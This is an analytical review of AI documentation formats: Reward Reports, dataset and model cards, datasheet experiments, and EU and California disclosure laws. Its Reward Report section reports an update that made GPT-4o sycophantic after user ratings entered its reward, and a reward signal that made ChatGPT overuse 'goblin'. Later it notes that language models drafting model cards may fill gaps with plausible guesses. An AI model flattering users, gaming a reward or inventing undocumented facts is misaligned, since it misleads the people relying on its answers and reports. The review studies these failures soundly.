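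Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback. In control feedback, a chatbot's answer depends on what the user has just written, but the model stays the same. In behaviour feedback, the developer uses data from conversations, such as ratings, to change the model. In exogenous feedback, the chatbot changes its surroundings, for instance by altering how people write or search the web, and those changes affect the system in turn. The reward function leaves out the costs of these effects, and designers find them hard to predict. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* therefore recommends documenting how the system and its surroundings develop.

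A Reward Report has six sections. *System details* covers who runs the system and the dates when the reward applies. *Optimisation intent* sets out the goal, the measures included in the reward, the "oversight metrics" that the designers monitor but don't reward, and known ways of failing. *Institutional interface* covers the people affected and how they can contest a decision. *Implementation* includes how the designers built the reward and combined its parts. *Evaluation* covers the tests and how far they apply to real use. *System maintenance* contains a review schedule, a changelog and a list of triggers for an earlier review, such as a measure crossing a safety threshold.

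Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the changelog with a hypothetical example in which software guides self-driving cars to smooth traffic at a Californian freeway exit. The system earned less reward on the road than in simulation, which triggered a technical review. The designers found that the 500-metre road in their simulation was too short for stop-and-go traffic to develop, so they extended it to 800 metres. The changelog entry is useful because it records what the designers expected, the evidence against it and what they changed.

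### BlenderBot 3 as an example

The main example of a real system is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve through user feedback. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the report from public documents, with help from Meta's team. Users could give each message a thumbs up or thumbs down but seldom did. They reacted positively to about 4% of messages from the largest version and flagged about 1% as off-topic and another 1% as nonsensical. Gilbert and colleagues warn that the chatbot may be far worse than these figures suggest, since people might rate only exceptional answers, and the evaluation section should contain warnings of this kind.

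The rest of the report is less complete. It describes the reward as minimising safety risk but also lists user votes among the performance measures, without explaining how the two relate. The entry on measurement is blank. Meta had not published a retraining schedule or said what would trigger a review, so the report suggests a public scandal as one possible trigger. By January 2023 there had been no updates to record, and most of the changelog is about a different Meta model.

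The template therefore helps outsiders find out what a company hasn't disclosed, but they can't supply the reward details themselves. Lambert says in *Deep RL Course documentation* that the burden of documentation falls on the public because many influential systems are inside private, largely unregulated corporations. Judging from BlenderBot 3, the public can probably do only part of this work, even when the company cooperates.

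### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is a better test of what a Reward Report might add, because the reward changed and the update went wrong. OpenAI withdrew it after users complained that the chatbot had become sycophantic. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The blogger Willison (2025) found that post thin, but compared the longer follow-up to a good postmortem of a service outage.

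The longer post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* says the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that testers were told to focus on tone and style, but their instructions didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI launched it after good results in A/B tests, which compare versions on separate groups of users. A Reward Report has a place to record each of these facts.

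| What happened | Where a Reward Report would record it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI added user ratings to the reward | Performance metrics |
| The changes weakened the primary reward signal | Reward details, including how the designers scaled each part |
| Short-term reactions counted for too much | Goal of reinforcement, including the planning horizon |
| Testers had no explicit instructions about sycophancy | Oversight metrics and known failure modes |
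| Some testers had doubts, but user tests went well | Evaluation validity |
| OpenAI withdrew the update | Changelog |

The entry on reward details might have helped most before the launch. OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial individually and that the combination may have caused the problem. Describing the whole reward in one place would at least have required somebody to consider how its parts interacted. The entry on evaluation would probably have made less difference. OpenAI already knew about the testers' doubts and decided to go ahead, so it lacked the second phase of accountability, in which somebody has to answer an objection.

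For standard model cards, the episode also supports the claim by Gilbert and colleagues that a new card for each update would not be enough. According to Willison, GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates, and each could have had its own card. But the tests before launch missed the sycophancy, so a card reporting those results would have looked reassuring.

The case for making Reward Reports a separate document is less convincing. A developer could add the reward and the reasons for changing it to a model card. Gilbert and colleagues call the changelog the key difference between Reward Reports and other documentation, but Hutchinson and colleagues also include one in their requirements template, and FactSheets keep every version. The more distinctive idea is to write down what the designers expect from a change and compare it with what happened. A developer who does this in an extended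 model card will get most of the benefit.

A later case at OpenAI shows why the records should also connect one model to the next. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that the habit was especially common among users of a personality called "Nerdy". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* says the company removed a reward signal that favoured mentions of the creatures and filtered the training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model showed the same habit without the Nerdy personality. A log of the reward signals and data behind each model might have shortened the search, although somebody would still have had to suspect a signal that looked harmless.

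In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) hoped that regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups would use the reports to oversee safety-critical systems. There is little sign that this has happened. Their project website still describes their February 2022 white paper as recently published and advertises for interns to help build up the reports. The site looks neglected, although work on the separate public collection on GitHub may be continuing. There is also no clear sign that any developer publishes Reward Reports for its own products. OpenAI's accounts of the sycophancy and the goblins contain much of what a changelog would, but the company wrote them after users had noticed a problem. A customer who needs to know about reward changes earlier should ask for notice of them in the contract.

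## Checking whether the documents get written and whether they help

It is hard to find out how often people use the six formats by name. The largest counts are of a simpler document, the dataset card on Hugging Face, a website where developers share datasets and models. The site's suggested template overlaps with the research proposals and, like data statements, has an entry called "curation rationale". The counts are therefore a reasonable guide to whether people document their data when a website gives them a form.

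### Which parts people fill in

Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined 24,065 dataset repositories on Hugging Face as of March 2023. About 58% had a card, but nearly half of those cards were empty, so only 30.9% of the repositories had any documentation. These accounted for 95% of all downloads. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had all five recommended sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets with no downloads. The figures don't show whether good documentation attracts users or popular datasets get better documentation because people ask for it.

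A card can have all five sections and still contain very little about risk. In the top 100 cards, the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up 2.1% of the text, while descriptions of the data and its structure took up about 70%. Software checked for section titles with text under them, so a section could pass with one useless sentence.

In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) looked in more detail at the web pages of 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four repositories, and checked them against a list of questions taken mostly from datasheets. The paper first appeared in 2023, so its results date from roughly the same period as the Hugging Face count.

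| Information on the dataset's page | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Tasks people have already used it for | 95% |
| Recommended uses | 62% |
| How the creators collected the data | 53% |
| When they collected it | 19% |
| Whether people consented (38 datasets about people) | 5% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |
| Ethical review | 1% |
| Analysis of the effects on people in the data | 0% |

The list also included three of the more elaborate modules from the original Dataset Nutrition Label: pair plots, the probabilistic model and ground truth correlations. None of the 100 datasets had any of them. Basic statistics were available for all of the datasets from Kaggle and OpenML but for none of those from Hugging Face. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to the fields each website builds into its pages. A repository that wants its users to list unsuitable uses should probably start by adding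 a field for them, although some users will enter only "none".

Newer counts mostly concern models. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers machine-readable inventories of what went into models on Hugging Face. About 39% of the inventories include any information on datasets: 65% for models that cite a research paper and 35% for the rest. So someone who downloads a model often can't tell which dataset's documentation to read.

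*AdaQE-CG* (2026) reports that documentation is more complete for popular models and, to a lesser extent, popular datasets. It also reports that datasets with crowdsourced labels tend to have less complete cards (a correlation of −0.384, on a scale from −1 to 1). These gaps matter because labels depend heavily on the annotators.

Of the 100 model cards covered in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 90% included evaluation metrics and about 60% included out-of-scope uses. But an earlier and much larger count, reported in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), found evaluation results in fewer than 30% of model cards. The 100 cards may be better than average, or some may name a metric without giving a result.

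### Whether the answers are right

Researchers have measured completeness much more than accuracy, because empty fields are easier to spot than wrong answers, which only someone who knows the dataset can recognise. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed frameworks and 22 empirical studies and found reports of both missing and wrong answers. Some public documents gave the wrong licence, which could lead a user to break the real one. Some practitioners misunderstood how bias could enter their work and wrote that bias wasn't relevant.

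Interviews from the summer of 2020 help explain how this happens. Heger, Marquis and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, gave 14 practitioners at one technology company the 51 questions from datasheets and asked them to describe a dataset they had recently worked with. Those who didn't know an answer typically didn't ask anyone else. Participants thought more about whether they had approval to use the data than about what might go wrong if they used it. They also didn't connect the questions with responsible AI, although these covered consent, privacy and demographic groups.

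Ten of the 14 chose data that arrived continuously, although the researchers had asked for fixed datasets, and some were unsure what counted as "the dataset". This problem could arise with any of the dataset formats. A document about a stream of data needs to state which period it covers, or readers will apply old answers to new data.

Several participants preferred to rely on code, which one called "the source of truth", because separate documents go out of date. But code may not show where the data came from. One team found a useful dataset that it couldn't use because nobody had recorded its source, so the team started writing its own provenance documents.

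Heger and colleagues stress that they were not evaluating datasheets, which are meant to be adapted and built into a team's usual tools. They also interviewed only 14 people from one company, so we can't tell from their study how common these habits are. But the wider review by Winecoff and Bogen points to a similar cause. Documentation does little to help people get promoted, and those who write it often don't benefit from it. A manager who wants accurate answers will probably have to give people time to find them and credit for doing so.

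Language models could save some of that time by drafting the documents, as *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) and *AdaQE-CG* both propose. *MetaGAI* (2026) provides a benchmark for comparing such drafts. A language model can draw on whatever the team has written down, such as papers, code, licences and test results, but it can't supply facts that nobody recorded, such as the annotators' ages.

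The model may fill such a gap with a plausible guess. Automatic drafts also make completeness a weaker sign of quality, because a full card no longer shows that a person spent time on it. A safer method is to have the model give a source for each answer and list the questions it couldn't answer, then have someone who built the dataset deal with those.

### Whether readers act differently

The most direct evidence comes from a datasheet experiment. In *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 machine learning engineers to plan a face recognition system for a jewellery chain that wanted to identify repeat offenders and suspicious behaviour. All received 171 sample photographs, chosen so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Eleven engineers, selected at random, also received a datasheet. The datasheet included statements that the data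 was skewed and that the people in the photographs had not necessarily consented to their publication.

The engineers thought aloud for about 25 minutes. Seven of the 11 with a datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if the datasheet made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 15% of the time. By the time an interviewer had asked about ethical or legal problems, everyone had named at least one except a participant who had been given the datasheet but hadn't opened it. A question from a colleague might therefore achieve much of the same effect.

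A datasheet can change how an engineer sees a project, even by recording that something was not done. One participant, an engineer, had dismissed most of the datasheet as irrelevant to the task, then read that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs. The engineer said, "now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable".

Engineers who noticed a problem didn't reliably find a good solution. The four engineers who considered replacing the dataset all had the datasheet, which is the best sign in the study that the datasheet affected a decision. But one engineer without a datasheet considered stopping the project. Two others, one from each group, thought about digitally darkening photographs of white people to balance the data. The one with the datasheet dropped the idea after realising that facial features also differ.

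Boyd's result probably applies best to data statements and Data Cards, which also describe who is in a dataset and how they got there. The datasheet prompted an engineer to notice an issue six times, three of them during technical passages, such as the one on how the curators selected the data. This supports the idea behind data statements that plain facts can raise ethical questions. The current Nutrition Label should work similarly for the uses its makers anticipated.

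The result is less informative about the other three formats. A FactSheet's reader is usually a customer who can't see the data and may be comparing prices as well as risks. A Reward Report is useful only if someone keeps reading it after release, which a 25-minute session can't test. The accountability framework relies on reviewers with some power over the project. Boyd's datasheet was also unusually frank about problems planted for the experiment. A real producer might not notice such problems or might prefer to leave them out.

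Direct tests of the six formats are scarcer. Winecoff and Bogen classify the original papers on data statements, the Nutrition Label, FactSheets and Reward Reports as feasibility analyses, meaning someone filled in the template to show it could be done. Data Cards had a study of practitioners at work, and the later paper on data statements had one in a research setting. Winecoff and Bogen don't list the accountability framework.

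*Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (Wildemann and Ambach, 2026) tested how a label modelled on the Dataset Nutrition Label affected people giving data, rather than people using it. In the experiment, 205 Swiss residents tried a chatbot about ballot initiatives and then decided whether to donate their conversations for training. The label made no significant difference, but 91.7% of participants agreed to donate, which left little room for it to raise the figure.

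More donations wouldn't have shown that the label helped people decide well. A better test would give some participants a careful project and others a careless one, and measure whether the label helps them tell the two apart.

None of these studies measured whether fewer people came to harm. For documentation to reduce harm, the reader has to notice the problem, have the authority to act, choose a remedy that works and apply it in time. Boyd's experiment covers noticing the problem and, to a small extent, choosing a remedy. Winecoff and Bogen describe the evidence linking documentation to better governance as limited, and their review suggests that readers often lack the authority to act. In one company, staff understood that racial identity was complicated, but the organisation recorded it in fixed, mutually exclusive categories because of business demands.

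### The charge of only looking responsible

Critics of self-written documents worry that a company can publish one, get credit for openness and change nothing. Boyd's experiment provides some support for this. One engineer who found the datasheet took its existence as a sign that "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". This engineer then read it closely and criticised it, but a busier person might have stopped there. Winecoff and Bogen found that some writers also fear that a list of ethical issues will give users a false sense of security.

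Bender and Friedman concede that data statements won't solve bias by themselves, and compare them to accessible workplace technology. Inaccessible software can prevent an employer from hiring disabled people, even though making it accessible doesn't ensure that they are hired. This is a good reply to the objection that documentation is pointless because it isn't sufficient. It doesn't fully answer the objection that documents mislead, because a reader may well take a datasheet as proof of care, while few people would take accessible software as proof of fair hiring.

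Another reply is that a published claim gives outsiders something to check. If a supplier writes that its service works equally well for men and women, a customer or journalist can test that and hold the supplier to it. This works when outsiders can get the dataset or try the service, and when the claim is specific enough to be wrong. It works badly for a closed system described in general terms, where the critics have the better argument. The mere existence of a document deserves no credit, but admissions that could lose the producer a customer, such as a list of uses to avoid, deserve some.

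### What is absorbing the formats

Parts of the six formats now appear in metadata standards and laws. Croissant, a format from the industry consortium MLCommons, describes a dataset's files and structure in machine-readable form. Its responsible-AI extension has fields for annotator demographics, known biases and maintenance plans, similar to entries in data statements and the accountability framework. Machine-readable fields make it easy to search thousands of datasets for, say, those with no record of who labelled them, but they don't make the answers more accurate.

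People who developed several of the rival formats, including data statements, the Nutrition Label, FactSheets, datasheets and model cards, published a joint framework in 2024 called CLeAR (comparable, legible, actionable and robust). CLeAR sets out principles for good documentation, so an organisation still needs a template. Winecoff and Bogen list no evaluation of it. The Zero Draft, a 2025 proposal for a formal standard, includes templates for datasets and models. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) uses these templates as a reference for studying the model cards on Hugging Face.

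Legal duties emphasize the sources and contents of training data. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release new general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's template covers the main public datasets, the websites that contributed most, and licensed, user and synthetic data. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary that includes the sources or owners of their datasets, whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted material, and when they collected it.

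Both laws overlap with the provenance entries in the six formats, and will probably be more useful to copyright holders than to someone choosing a dataset. Neither requires the annotators' demographics or a list of unsuitable uses. A developer could therefore comply with both and still leave out the information missing from 98 of the 100 datasets in the survey by Rondina and colleagues. A buyer who needs it will have to ask for a data statement or a Data Card.

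### The 2026 scenario

In Bender and Friedman's 2018 scenario, compulsory data statements lead researchers to copy old ones and also keep some new institutions out of conferences. The Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for research on language software, proposes requiring the statements in papers in 2026 and adopts a strict standard in 2028. The number of papers from under-represented regions then falls abruptly. The association discovers that it has been rejecting papers without review because their data statements were missing or inadequate, and that many came from institutions new to its conferences. It sets up a mentoring service and considers relaxing the standard.

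They wrote that their scenarios were "not predictive", and used this one to look for side effects that the association could prevent. They advised letting people use data statements widely before standardising them, and having mentors in place before problems arise.

By 2022 the association's own reviewing system had taken a milder approach, introducing a checklist on which authors state whether they documented the languages and demographic groups in their data and reported the basic characteristics of their annotators. Authors can answer "no" and explain why, so a researcher without the records or experience to write a full data statement can still submit a paper. However, readers may then get a one-line explanation instead of the facts a data statement would have given them.
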